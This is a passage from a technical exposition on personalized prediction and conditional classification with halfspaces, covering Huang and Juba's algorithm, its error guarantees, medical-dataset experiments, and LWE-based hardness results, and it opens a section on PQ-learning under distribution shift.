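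## Reference classes that must contain the test point

A homogeneous halfspace selector refuses half of all patients, and the patient who needs a prediction may be one of them. To avoid this, Huang and Juba's personalized prediction method starts with the patient, searches for a region that contains her, and fits a simple rule to that region.

### A new search for every patient

The simpler version of the task is reference class learning. The learner receives labelled examples and a query point $x^*$. It must return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a permitted region $S$ that contains $x^*$ and satisfies

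$$\Pr[y=1 \mid x\in S] \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

In the hospital, this is a group of patients that includes the new one and in which the treatment nearly always works.

In personalized prediction, the learner also chooses the classifier. It must return a classifier $c$ and a region $S$ containing $x^*$ such that, for every permitted pair $(c', S')$ whose region also contains $x^*$,

$$\Pr[c(x)\ne y \mid x\in S] \le \alpha\,\Pr[c'(x)\ne y \mid x\in S'] + \varepsilon.$$

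If $\alpha = 1$, the guarantee is additive. If there is only one classifier to choose from, the problem becomes reference class learning, where $y=1$ now means that the classifier is right about a patient.

Suppose one rule errs on 1% of patients with above-average blood pressure, and another errs on 2% of those with below-average blood pressure. In conditional classification, the learner picks the first rule and its region, and the hospital makes no prediction for anyone else. In personalized prediction, a patient with below-average blood pressure gets a prediction from the second rule, which has a 2% error rate.

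The rules can be very simple because each has to work in only one region. Huang and Juba use classifiers that use about two measurements, so that a doctor can follow the reasoning. They cite Rosenfeld and colleagues (2015), who found that some attributes strongly predict gastrointestinal cancer within a certain subpopulation but not in general.

The drawback is computing time, because every patient requires a new search. With a fixed selector, the hospital searches once and then only has to compute a score for each patient.

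The regions are also less personal than the name suggests. With Gaussian inputs, each region contains half of all patients, many of whom may have little in common with the new patient. Membership depends only on the direction in which a patient differs from the average, so someone slightly above average in both weight and blood pressure belongs to the same regions as someone ten times as far above average in both.

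### Refusing when the search fails

Huang and Juba's algorithm never abstains. It uses the best pair it finds, however high that pair's error. A hospital could add a rule that refuses to predict when the conditional error on the best region found exceeds a limit, such as 5%. Coverage would then be the share of patients for whom the search finds an acceptable region, though each region would still contain half of all patients.

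The hospital would need held-out data to check the limit. With 10,000 held-out patients, about 5,000 fall in any one region, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the region's true error by the measured error plus 1.7 percentage points, at 95% confidence. But each new patient has a new region. To be 95% confident about the regions of the next 1,000 patients all at once, the hospital has to test each region at significance level $0.05/1{,}000$, which raises the margin to 3.1 points.

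A refusal doesn't prove that no good region exists, because the search is approximate and may miss one. Elimination for k-DNFs refuses a patient only when no errorless k-DNF accepts her, so its refusals are more informative.

### Keeping the patient in the region

The algorithm adapts the gradient method for conditional classification. Each round still moves $w$ a small step against the projected gradient, which depends only on the errors in the current region, and the algorithm still keeps the best vector at the end. Two changes keep the new patient in the region:

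1. The search starts with the vector that points in her own direction, rescaled to length 1.
2. If a gradient step gives her a negative score, the region no longer contains her. The algorithm then removes the part of $w$ that lies along her direction and rescales the rest to length 1. This projection puts her exactly on the boundary.

Let $v$ be the direction of the best halfspace that contains the patient. Her score under $v$ can't be negative, so the angle between her direction and $v$ is at most 90 degrees. The search can therefore start from her direction, whereas the earlier algorithm had no such starting point and had to run two searches from opposite vectors. The advantage is small when there are many measurements. With 50 Gaussian measurements, the starting angle is typically about 84 degrees.

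The projection never increases the angle between $w$ and $v$, so it does not undo the progress made by the gradient step. Suppose the hospital uses weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, in standard units. The new patient is heavy but otherwise average, so her direction is $(1, 0, 0)$. The best halfspace has direction $v = (0.28, 0.96, 0)$, and an earlier projection has left $w$ at $(0, 0, 1)$.

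The errors in the current region tend towards high weight and low blood pressure, so the gradient step moves $w$ to $(-0.3, 0.4, 1)$. This gives the patient a score of −0.3 and excludes her. The projection sets the first coordinate to zero, giving $(0, 0.4, 1)$.

| | Patient's score before rescaling | Angle to the best halfspace |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0 | 90° |
| After the gradient step | −0.3 | 74.4° |
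| After the projection | 0 | 69.1° |

The algorithm's actual steps are much smaller, but the same argument applies to all of them. Let $\bar{x}$ be the patient's direction, and rescale the vector after the gradient step to length 1. We can split it and $v$ into parts along $\bar{x}$ and parts perpendicular to it:

$$w = -a\bar{x} + r, \qquad v = b\bar{x} + s.$$

Here $a$ is positive because the current region excludes the patient, and $b$ is at least zero because the best one includes her. The cosine of the angle between $w$ and $v$ is

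$$\langle w, v\rangle = -ab + \langle r, s\rangle.$$

The projection removes $-a\bar{x}$, and with it the term $-ab$, so the inner product can't decrease. The remaining vector $r$ has length less than 1, so rescaling it to length 1 multiplies the inner product by a factor greater than 1. This can't lower the inner product, which wasn't negative to begin with because the angle was at most 90 degrees. The cosine therefore doesn't decrease, so the angle doesn't increase.

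Huang and Juba track the angle because the earlier proof relied on the sum of the errors' distances from the boundary, and a projection could increase that sum.

The rest of the proof is a counting argument. As long as the region is much worse than the best one and the angle isn't small, each gradient step reduces the angle by at least a fixed amount proportional to $\varepsilon^{5/4}$. The angle starts at 90 degrees or less, so there can be at most about $\varepsilon^{-5/4}$ such steps. By then, the search must have produced either a region with low error or a vector close to $v$. A vector close to $v$ also gives a region with low error, because that region differs from the best one only in a thin wedge.

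### The fourth-root guarantee

If some homogeneous halfspace containing the patient has conditional error at most $\varepsilon$, the algorithm finds one that also contains her and, with high probability, has error

$$O(\varepsilon^{1/4}).$$

For personalized prediction with sparse linear classifiers, which come from the same list-learning method as before, the error bound is $O(\text{opt}^{1/4})$ plus a small additive error, where opt is the lowest achievable error. Ignoring constants and the additive error, the bound is 0.1 when opt is 0.0001. In 2026 Huang and Juba described the same result as an approximation factor of order $\text{opt}^{-3/4}$, which is 1,000 for the same opt.

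The guarantee applies to a wider range of inputs than the Gaussian ones of the earlier theorem. Huang and Juba call a distribution well-behaved if four numbers describe it:

- $K$ limits how often patients have extreme scores. In every direction $u$ and for every $p \ge 1$, $\left(\mathbb{E}|\langle x,u\rangle|^p\right)^{1/p} \le Kp$.
- $U$ limits how densely patients can cluster when we look at only one or two directions.
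- $L$ is a minimum density near the centre, so that no direction has a gap there.
- $R$ is the smallest share of patients in any halfspace that contains the average patient.

Gaussian distributions qualify, as do many other single-peaked distributions and uniform distributions over many solid shapes. The last condition also limits coverage, because a homogeneous halfspace and its opposite each contain at least a share $R$ of all patients. Records with yes-or-no features don't qualify, because each feature's values are concentrated at two points. The data must also average zero. A hospital can shift its data to meet this requirement, but the shift changes which regions count as homogeneous halfspaces.

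Huang and Juba give the constant in front of $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ as

$$U\sqrt{\frac{2(2K+1)}{R^2L}} + \frac1R + 1.$$

For standard Gaussian inputs we can take $K = 1$, $U = 1.25$, $L = 0.24$ and $R = 1/2$, which gives about 15.5. The table shows the effect.

| Error of the best region | Its square root | Its fourth root | Fourth root with the Gaussian constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001% | 0.01% | 1% | 15% |
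| 0.0001% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 49% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | above 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 32% | above 100% |

With the constant included, the guaranteed error rate is better than a coin flip's only if the classifier errs on about one patient in a million in the best region, so in practice a hospital can learn almost nothing from the theorem about the error it will get.

A refusal is also weak evidence that no low-error region exists. If the search returns a region with 20% error, we can conclude only that the best region's error is probably above 0.16%, the fourth power of 20%, even if we ignore the constant factor. The hospital would refuse the patient, although a region with 0.2% error might exist.

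### Why the bound is weaker than a square root

In both proofs, errors outside the best halfspace pull $w$ in the right direction, and the few errors inside it may pull the other way. If the errors outside have probability $p$, their pull is at least proportional to $p^2$. The proofs differ in how they limit the opposite pull.

For Gaussian inputs, Huang and Juba calculated how far out the rare errors can lie, which limits their pull to about $\varepsilon\sqrt{2\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$. For well-behaved inputs, they use the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which gives a much larger limit of $2K\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01% and $K = 1$, this limit is 0.02, compared with 0.0004 for Gaussian inputs. Under the larger limit, the step is certain to go the right way only if $p^2$ exceeds a multiple of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, that is, if $p$ exceeds a multiple of $\varepsilon^{1/4}$.

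Huang and Juba attribute the difference to the difficulty of bounding the tails of a general distribution from below, and they leave open whether the fourth root can be improved. Their own condition on $K$ seems to allow it. Hölder's inequality, a generalization of Cauchy-Schwarz, limits the opposite pull to $Kp\,\varepsilon^{1-1/p}$ for any $p \ge 1$, where $p$ is now the exponent in the condition on $K$. Choosing $p = \ln(1/\varepsilon)$ gives

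$$e\,K\,\varepsilon\ln(1/\varepsilon),$$

where $e$ is about 2.72. In the example this is 0.0025, and the rest of the argument would then give an error of about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The disadvantage is that the useful part of the gradient could be much smaller, so measuring it would take about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples instead of $1/\varepsilon$.

### The number of examples

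The theorem can't hold for every number of measurements $d$, because it requires only about $1/\varepsilon$ examples, up to constants and logarithms, regardless of $d$. Suppose the hospital has 2,000 Gaussian measurements for each of 1,000 patients, and the treatment works exactly on one side of an unknown hyperplane through the centre, with normal vector $v$. The records contain no information about the part of $v$ perpendicular to all of them, which typically accounts for half of its squared length. Any vector the learner chooses will usually be at least about 45 degrees from $v$, so the treatment will fail for at least about a quarter of the patients in the region the learner selects.

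The proof has two gaps that explain the missing $d$. First, it shows that the sample gives an accurate projected gradient for a vector fixed in advance, but the algorithm reuses the sample in every round, so from the second round onward, the vector depends on the sample. Second, the proof shows accuracy only along the direction that leads to $v$. Its bound on the angle assumes that the measured gradient has length at most 1, but sampling noise in the other directions can make it longer unless the number of examples is at least proportional to $d$.

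For a hospital with 50 measurements, the second gap hardly matters, because $1/\varepsilon$ is much larger than 50. Drawing new examples in every round, as the earlier algorithm does, would close the first gap. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01%, this would take about $10^5$ rounds of $10^4$ examples, or $10^9$ examples in total before constants and logarithms. This is still far fewer than the $10^{25}$ or more that the earlier theorem requires with ten measurements.

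Choosing the classifier as well takes more data and much more computation. The sample needed to build the list of classifiers grows with $\log d$ and with the inverse fourth power of the permitted additive error. With 50 measurements, classifiers that use two measurements each, and an additive error of 10%, the sample is about 115,000 patients, ignoring constants. The list has about $3\times10^{13}$ classifiers, and the algorithm searches for a region for each one every time a new patient arrives.

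### Five medical datasets

Huang and Juba tested the method on five small medical datasets from a standard public collection. They trained on a random two thirds of each dataset and tested on the rest, using classifiers that rely on two measurements. Building the list from even 128 patients with 30 measurements each would have taken about 2,300 hours, so for three of the datasets they built it from a small part of the training data.

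| Dataset | Measurements | Training patients | Patients used for the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman (survival after breast cancer surgery) | 3 | 204 | 204 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 8 | 512 | 192 |
| Hepatitis | 20 | 103 | 103 |
| Hypothyroid | 20 | 2,109 | 64 |
| WDBC (breast cancer diagnosis) | 30 | 379 | 48 |

They compared it with five standard methods and with the single two-measurement classifier from the list that did best on the training data. That last comparison shows how much the personal regions help. These are the error rates on the test patients:

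| Method | Haberman | Pima | Hepatitis | Hypothyroid | WDBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 26.5% | 24.6% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Linear support vector machine | 26.5% | 25.0% | 15.4% | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| Nonlinear support vector machine | 29.4% | 23.4% | 13.5% | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| Boosted trees | 35.3% | 23.4% | 21.2% | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| Random forest | 30.4% | 23.0% | 15.4% | 1.4% | 5.8% |
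| Single two-measurement classifier | 27.5% | 28.5% | 23.1% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| Personalized prediction | 27.5% | 24.6% | 15.4% | 3.8% | 4.7% |

Personalized prediction had lower error than the single classifier on four datasets and tied with it on Haberman. Huang and Juba report 95% confidence in the improvement for Hypothyroid and WDBC, and 85% for Pima and Hepatitis. On WDBC, personalized prediction made 9 errors among 190 test patients, while the single classifier made 15. A difference that small can reach 95% confidence only if the test compares the two methods patient by patient.

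Four of the five standard methods did significantly better than personalized prediction on Hypothyroid, where its error was nearly three times that of boosted trees. No other difference from a standard method was significant at the 95% level. Personalized prediction matched logistic regression on Pima and Hepatitis, which is a good result for a rule that a doctor can read, but the Hepatitis result is weak evidence because there were only 52 test patients.

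Huang and Juba write that their method did best on Haberman, but by their own figures it made 28 errors on 102 patients, while logistic regression and the linear support vector machine each made 27. They also say the Haberman classifier uses all the dataset's measurements, which would be three, but they report using two for every dataset.

The method made a prediction for every test patient, so the experiment doesn't show whether abstaining on patients with poor regions would have lowered the error. Several of the datasets also have yes-or-no features, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

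### Averages and individual patients

A region's error rate is still only an average, and the region may group a patient by the wrong attribute. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) recounts how a woman at the historian John Hope Franklin's club in Washington wrongly inferred his role from the race of the club's attendants. Whether he was wearing a uniform or dinner attire would have been a better guide. A hospital can use only the attributes in its records, so no search for a region will find an important difference that the records omit.

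Even the average can be misleading when each patient has her own region. Suppose the hospital uses two Gaussian measurements, so that patients form a round cloud, and predicts that the treatment works for everyone. The treatment actually fails in three narrow, evenly spaced wedges that extend outward from the centre, each containing 5% of all patients.

Every patient belongs to some half of the cloud that contains exactly one wedge, and no half contains less than that. The best region for each patient therefore has an error rate of 10%. A hospital with a limit of 10% would accept everyone, but its predictions would be wrong for 15% of them. The overall rate is higher because three such halves cover the whole cloud and overlap only on successes. The successes in the overlaps count towards the error rates of two regions, while each failure counts towards only one.

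This can't happen with a single fixed selector. The hospital would choose one half and refuse everyone else, and its error rate on accepted patients would be that half's rate of 10%. A hospital that uses personalized prediction with a refusal rule should therefore also measure the error rate of the whole procedure on held-out patients, running a separate search for each.

Two acceptable regions can also give the same patient opposite predictions. Suppose the treatment works for everyone with above-average weight and fails for everyone else. If we rotate the boundary of the above-average region by 7.2 degrees, the treatment fails for 4% of the patients in the new region. If we rotate the boundary of the below-average region by the same angle in the other direction, the treatment works for 4% of the patients in that one. The two new regions overlap, and a patient in the overlap belongs both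 to a region where the treatment works for 96% of patients and to one where it fails for 96%.

Such conflicts affect only a small share of patients for any pair of regions. One of the two regions gives the wrong prediction for each patient in their overlap, so the overlap can't contain more patients than the regions' combined errors, which here make up 4% of all patients. But different rotations affect different patients, and in total 8% of patients fall in two regions that meet a 4% limit and give opposite predictions.

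In this example, the region with the lower error always gives the right answer, but an approximate search may find either. A cautious hospital could search for both kinds of region, as Juba suggested for k-DNFs, and abstain if both meet the limit. With an exact search, it would then refuse 8% of its patients, even though a single measurement predicts every outcome correctly.

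## Cryptographic limits on finding the best halfspace

Even on Gaussian inputs, the polynomial-time algorithms for conditional classification and personalized prediction guarantee only about the square root or the fourth root of the best possible error. In April 2026, Huang and Juba showed that an algorithm that always came within a small additive error of the best homogeneous halfspace could also solve Learning With Errors (LWE), a problem that cryptographers use to build encryption systems. An improvement of this kind is therefore unlikely. Unlike earlier lower bounds for statistical query algorithms, which cover only methods that work with averages, this result covers every algorithm, but it rests on the unproven assumption that LWE is hard.

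### Learning With Errors

LWE uses equations in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Suppose the modulus is 17 and the secret is the pair (3, 5). Each equation multiplies the two secret numbers by known coefficients, adds the results and keeps the remainder after division by 17. The coefficients (1, 4) give 3 + 20 = 23, which leaves 6, and the coefficients (2, 1) give 6 + 5 = 11. These two equations are enough to recover the secret. Doubling the first and subtracting the second shows that 7 times the second secret number leaves a remainder of 1, so that number is 5.

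A small error ruins this method. If the first answer is 7 instead of 6, the same steps give 15 instead of 5. With hundreds of unknowns, each step of the elimination enlarges the errors until the secret can't be recovered. Trying all 289 possible secrets works for two unknowns, but the number of possible secrets grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

In the version used in hardness proofs, an algorithm receives many random coefficient vectors, each paired with a number. It must decide whether the numbers are noisy answers that come from one hidden secret or are random, but it does not have to find the secret.

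The main evidence that this is hard comes from lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Oded Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for LWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for estimating the length of a lattice's shortest non-zero vector, and Chris Peikert gave a version in 2009 that needs no quantum computer. The fastest known algorithms for this lattice problem take exponential time. Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, stresses that these proofs rely on worst-case hardness. An efficient algorithm for random LWE problems would give one that works on every lattice, including the hardest ones. The random constraint problems used to show that conjunctions are hard to learn have no such worst-case support.

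Huang and Juba need a strong form of the assumption, that no algorithm solves LWE in sub-exponential time. An algorithm that took $2^{\sqrt d}$ steps for $d$ unknowns would refute it. For $d = 1{,}000$, that is about 3 billion steps, whereas $2^d$ is about $10^{301}$.

### The continuous version

Patients have Gaussian measurements rather than whole-number coefficients, so the proof uses a continuous form of LWE. The secret is now a direction $s$ of length 1, and each patient's record $x$ comes with the number

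$$y' = \left(\langle x, s\rangle + z\right) \bmod T,$$

where $z$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The patient's score along the secret direction can be any number, but $y'$ gives only its position within a repeating interval of length $T$, slightly blurred. The task is to distinguish such data from data in which $y'$ is a random number between 0 and $T$.

Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan proved in 2022 that this problem is as hard as ordinary LWE. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*, sharpened the proof so that it also covers longer intervals. A direct translation of LWE gives intervals of length about $1/\sqrt d$, which would rule out only learners with tiny errors. To get longer ones, they start from secrets in which only $k$ of the $d$ numbers are non-zero. The interval then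 has length proportional to

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{k\log d}}.$$

A smaller $k$ makes the interval longer but the secret easier to guess, because there are about $d^k$ secrets to try. Under the assumption, no algorithm is much faster than trying them all. For every $\alpha$ below 1, the problem takes more than $d^{k^\alpha}$ steps, up to constants in the exponent.

### Hiding a halfspace in thin bands

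Huang and Juba record a success if $y'$ lies in the first half of the interval and a failure otherwise. Successes and failures therefore alternate in thin bands along the secret direction. With $T = 0.1$ and no noise, the treatment works for scores from 0 to 0.05, fails from 0.05 to 0.10, works from 0.10 to 0.15, and so on.

The homogeneous halfspace in the secret direction accepts everyone with a positive score. It contains slightly more successes than failures, because each success band lies a little closer to the centre than the failure band after it, where the bell curve is denser. For example, 1.18% of patients have scores from 1.00 to 1.05, where the treatment works, and 1.12% have scores from 1.05 to 1.10, where it fails. Over all the bands in the halfspace, successes make up 25.5% of all patients and failures 24.5%. The pattern is reversed on the other side of the boundary, so the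 halfspace predicts correctly for 51% of all patients.

Noise reduces this advantage because it changes the outcomes of patients near the edges of the bands. To bound the remaining advantage, Huang and Juba write the alternating outcomes as a sum of sine waves. Their bound on each wave's contribution is positive, so they can keep the first and drop the rest. For $T \le 1/\pi$, the accuracy of the secret halfspace is at least

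$$\frac12 + \frac{T}{2\pi^2}\,e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/T^2}.$$

With $T = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, the exponential is about 0.82 and the second term is about 0.0042, so the halfspace is right for at least 50.4% of patients. Computing the whole sum gives about 50.7%, which is close to the bound. With a noise of 0.05, as wide as the bands, the guaranteed accuracy is only 50.004%.

The data contain a much stronger pattern than these numbers indicate. Someone who knew the secret direction and the width of the bands could predict the outcome correctly for about 84% of patients. But if the direction is off by three degrees, the scores shift by about half a period, and the halfspace loses more than 99% of its advantage over chance. A search that starts from a wrong direction therefore gets almost no information about how to correct it.

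### Using a learner to detect the bands

Suppose a learner always finds a halfspace whose accuracy is within 0.2 percentage points of the best. On the banded data, that halfspace must be right for at least 50.2% of patients. If the outcomes are random, every halfspace is right for exactly half of them. Measuring the halfspace's accuracy on fresh records distinguishes the two cases, and by Hoeffding's inequality, about 1.3 million records are enough for 95% confidence in either case. An efficient learner would thus give an efficient way to solve continuous LWE, and therefore ordinary LWE.

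The same argument applies to selectors. Suppose the hospital recommends the treatment to everyone it accepts. The treatment works for at least 50.4% of patients in the secret halfspace, but if outcomes are random, it works for exactly half of the patients in any region. A learner that came close enough to the lowest conditional error could tell the two cases apart. This problem is conditional classification with a single classifier. Huang and Juba call it positive-reliable learning, although their benchmark may have false positives and the usual definition allows none.

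The theorem concerns the computing time needed to find the secret direction, not the number of examples. Ignoring constants, agnostic learning of halfspaces needs only about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, where $d$ is the number of measurements and $\varepsilon$ is the additive error. With 50 measurements and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 percentage points, that is 12.5 million examples. A learner with unlimited computing time could find the secret direction from these records by comparing all halfspaces.

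### The theorem

If LWE is hard even for sub-exponential algorithms, then for every $c > 0$ no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error within

$$\frac{1}{(\log d)^{1/2+c}}$$

of the best homogeneous halfspace on Gaussian inputs. Huang and Juba prove this both for the ordinary error and for the conditional error.

The formula comes from the trade-off in the length of the intervals. If $k$ grows with $d$, even as a small power of $\log d$, then $d^{k^\alpha}$ grows faster than any polynomial. The advantage of the secret halfspace is proportional to $T$, that is, to $1/\sqrt{k\log d}$. When $k$ is a small power of $\log d$, this is only slightly smaller than $1/\sqrt{\log d}$.

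For smaller errors, the theorem gives a longer running time. It rules out every algorithm that takes time

$$d^{\,O\left(1/(\varepsilon\sqrt{\log d})^{2\alpha}\right)}$$

for any $\alpha$ below 1, as long as $\varepsilon$ isn't much smaller than $1/\sqrt{d\log d}$. The best known agnostic learner takes time $d^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$, so little room remains between the two. With a million measurements and an error of 1%, the exponent is about 10,000 for the known algorithm and up to about 720 in the lower bound, if we leave out all constants. For much smaller errors the lower bound has to level off, because a brute-force search always succeeds in time exponential in $d$, apart from logarithmic factors.

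Before 2022, the best lower bound that covered all algorithms was far weaker. Klivans and Kothari showed in 2014, under a different assumption, that the exponent must be at least proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which is 4.6 for an error of 1%. Their hard cases could not give a better bound, because an algorithm solves them in about the time that this bound requires.

### Whether earlier results covered homogeneous halfspaces

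Researchers disagree about how new the 2026 theorem is. In their 2024 paper on reliable learning, Diakonikolas and colleagues wrote that the earlier cryptographic results, by Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren and by Tiegel, hold even for homogeneous halfspaces. Huang and Juba wrote in 2026 that the Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren result does not necessarily hold for them, and presented their own theorem as a strict generalization.

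Huang and Juba are right that the theorem, as published, doesn't guarantee that a homogeneous halfspace, one whose boundary passes through the origin, does better than chance. The 2023 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues allows a halfspace to have any threshold and states only that some halfspace does better than chance on the banded data. According to Huang and Juba, the proof compares two parallel halfspaces and shows that at least one of them does better than chance. Two different parallel boundaries can't both pass through the origin, so the halfspace that does better may not be homogeneous.

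But Tiegel defines halfspaces without a threshold, so his theorem, as stated, is about homogeneous halfspaces. It gives an exponent of $1/\varepsilon^2$ up to a logarithmic factor, and it applies to learners that can return any classifier. Huang and Juba don't cite it. The 2023 construction also works for homogeneous halfspaces, because the halfspace through the centre beats chance. This follows from comparing each success band with the failure band after it, since the outcomes alternate in bands without noise.

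The 2024 claim therefore seems correct for ordinary agnostic learning. The result for conditional error follows quickly from it, because the error identity implies that an additive guarantee for either kind of error on homogeneous halfspaces also holds for the other. Yet in 2025 Huang and Juba still listed no lower bound for homogeneous halfspaces in either problem. Their 2026 paper gives a direct proof with an explicit formula for the advantage, and new results on fairness auditing.

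### General halfspaces

Huang and Juba had already proved a similar theorem in 2025 for conditional classification with general halfspaces, whose coverage must lie between two limits. They showed that a good algorithm for conditional classification would also solve agnostic learning, and then relied on the 2023 theorem instead of constructing new hard cases.

General halfspaces differ in coverage, so the one with the lowest conditional error may have a high ordinary error. The limits on coverage solve this problem. Suppose the algorithm for conditional classification is accurate to one percentage point. We run it 100 times, first for coverage between 0% and 1%, then between 1% and 2%, and so on. One of these ranges contains the coverage of the halfspace with the lowest ordinary error. In that run, the algorithm returns a halfspace with nearly the same coverage and a conditional error at most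 one point higher. By the error identity, its ordinary error is at most three points higher. We then compare the 100 results on fresh data to find a good one. Huang and Juba's bound, which includes the sampling errors, is six points.

An efficient algorithm for conditional classification with a small additive error would therefore contradict the 2023 theorem. The argument works for any input distribution and for any family of regions that contains the complement of each of its members. By a similar argument, an algorithm for conditional classification with error at most $1+\alpha$ times opt gives nearly the same guarantee for agnostic learning. Nobody has proved the converse, so conditional classification could be strictly harder.

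### Adding a query point

Personalized prediction requires a region that contains a given patient. This leaves fewer regions to search but doesn't make the problem easier. Huang and Juba showed in 2025 that an efficient algorithm for personalized prediction can also do conditional classification, provided that every permitted region has at least some minimum coverage $\mu$.

The method draws random patients, uses each in turn as the query point, and keeps the best region it finds. If one of the patients lies in the best region, the search using that patient must find a region that is nearly as good. With $\mu$ = 10%, at least one of 29 random patients lies in the best region with 95% probability. The number of searches is proportional to $1/\mu$, so the procedure stays efficient. The hardness of conditional classification with general halfspaces therefore also applies to personalized prediction.

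A shorter argument, not from Huang and Juba's papers, works for homogeneous halfspaces. Reversing the sign of every measurement in any record $x$ gives $-x$, whose score is minus the score of $x$. At least one of the two scores is zero or positive, so every homogeneous halfspace, including the best one, contains $x$ or $-x$. Two searches, one with each as the query point, are therefore enough to find a region nearly as good as the best. The argument needs no random sampling or minimum coverage.

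By the 2026 theorem, no polynomial-time algorithm for personalized prediction with homogeneous halfspaces can then guarantee a conditional error within $1/(\log d)^{1/2+c}$ of that of the best region containing the patient. This difficulty can't come only from a few unusual patients, because an algorithm that failed for only 1% of random patients would still detect the bands. For a random patient $x$, both $x$ and $-x$ follow the standard Gaussian distribution, so the algorithm would fail for $x$ or $-x$ at most 2% of the time.

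### Why the fast reliable learner is no contradiction

The 2024 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues learns homogeneous halfspaces reliably on Gaussian inputs in polynomial time. This result does not conflict with the 2026 theorem because the two use different benchmarks, although the theorem concerns the same halfspaces, the same inputs and errors on only one side of the boundary.

The 2024 algorithm competes with the best halfspace that has no false positives. The banded data has no such halfspace, and even the secret halfspace contains failures at a rate of about 49.3%. The algorithm may therefore predict failure for everyone whether the outcomes follow the bands or are random, so its output doesn't help distinguish the two cases.

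The 2026 theorem is about learners that must come close to the best halfspace even when that halfspace makes many errors. On the banded data, such a learner has to find the one direction in which 49.3% of the accepted patients are failures, compared with 50% in other directions. Trustworthy failures, which the 2024 algorithm uses to find its direction, do not help this learner.

Between these extremes are halfspaces with a few errors, which matter most in practice. There, the 2025 algorithm of Huang and Juba reaches a conditional error of about the square root of opt. For homogeneous halfspaces on Gaussian inputs, the known results are:

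| Conditional error of the best halfspace | What polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee |
|---|---|
| 0% | any chosen error above 0% |
| Small but above 0% | about the square root of the best error; a constant multiple of it may be possible |
| Close to 50% | no error within $1/(\log d)^{1/2+c}$ of the best, if LWE is sub-exponentially hard |

The square-root guarantee means that the 2025 algorithm already has an error below $\varepsilon$ when opt is below about $\varepsilon^2$, ignoring constants and logarithms. So an additive error of 10% can be hard to reach only if the best halfspace errs on more than about 1% of the patients it accepts.

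### What stays possible

The theorem describes what happens as the number of measurements $d$ grows, and it gives no usable number for a particular hospital. The value of $1/\sqrt{\log d}$ is about 0.51 with 50 measurements and 0.27 with a million, and it reaches 1% only when $d$ is about $10^{4343}$. For any fixed additive error, the known agnostic learner runs in polynomial time, but the exponent is too large for practical use.

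The hard cases are also artificial, since treatment outcomes are unlikely to alternate in thin bands along a secret combination of measurements. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for all possible outcomes, but an algorithm could still do well on every dataset a hospital will ever have, or have a guarantee that holds under some assumption about the outcomes.

Multiplicative guarantees also remain open. In the banded data, opt is about 49.3%, so a learner guaranteed an error of at most 1.02 times opt may return a halfspace with an error of 50%, no better than chance. The construction therefore excludes only factors extremely close to 1. Huang and Juba write that no multiplicative lower bound is known for learning halfspaces or for its one-sided version, and that any non-trivial one could be a breakthrough. If opt is 0.01%, a guarantee of a constant multiple of opt, which ordinary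 agnostic learning already has, would reduce the conditional error from about 1% to a small multiple of 0.01%, ignoring constants.

A multiplicative lower bound requires a quantity that is zero when outcomes are random, and fairness auditing provides one. An auditor looks for the subgroup whose share of the successes differs most from its share of the population. This difference is zero for every halfspace when outcomes are random, and positive for the secret halfspace when they are banded. An auditor that always found even a thousandth of the largest difference could therefore distinguish random outcomes from banded ones. Huang and Juba conclude that no polynomial-time auditor can guarantee any fraction that shrinks only polynomially with $d$, extending a 2024 result for general halfspaces to homogeneous ones. The argument doesn't carry over to error, which is one half instead of zero when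 outcomes are random.

It is also unclear how much harder general halfspaces are than homogeneous ones. Huang and Juba suggest that a stronger lower bound may hold for halfspaces with a higher threshold, which accept fewer patients. The banded data give this some support. With $T = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, the treatment works for 50.7% of patients with scores above 0 and for 51.7% of those with scores above 1.6, who make up 5.5% of all patients. A learner restricted to regions of that size would reveal the bands even if its additive error were more than twice as large.

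## Refusing inputs from a changed or hostile distribution

Suppose a hospital has certified its selector at a conditional error of 1%, using its own patients. A new clinic then starts sending patients, all of whom resemble the 1% of accepted patients whom the classifier gets wrong. The selector accepts them all and every prediction is wrong, even though the certificate was correct for the old distribution.

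*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives one example of a natural change in distribution and one of a hostile change. A system trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss abnormalities due to COVID-19, and spammers alter explicit images until they get past a filter. A spammer who finds one image that the filter gets wrong can send it repeatedly and push the error rate towards 100%.

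The unanimity rule predicts only when all classifiers consistent with the training data agree. If the class contains the true classifier, these predictions are correct wherever the input came from, even if an adversary chose it. But the rule can refuse almost every input, even when the distribution hasn't changed. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a learner can refuse far less if it sees the new inputs, without their labels, before it chooses the selector.

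### PQ-learning

Let $P$ be the distribution of the hospital's past patients and $Q$ that of the new clinic's. The learner receives labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled ones from $Q$. It outputs a classifier $h$ and an accepted region $S$. Up to a factor of two in $\varepsilon$, PQ-learning requires that, with high probability,

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[x\in S \text{ and } h(x)\ne f(x)] \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{x\sim P}[x\notin S]\le\varepsilon.$$

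PQ-learning assumes that the true classifier $f$ belongs to a known class and is the same for both groups. It therefore covers a change in which patients arrive, but not in how they respond to the treatment. $P$ and $Q$ may otherwise differ in any way.

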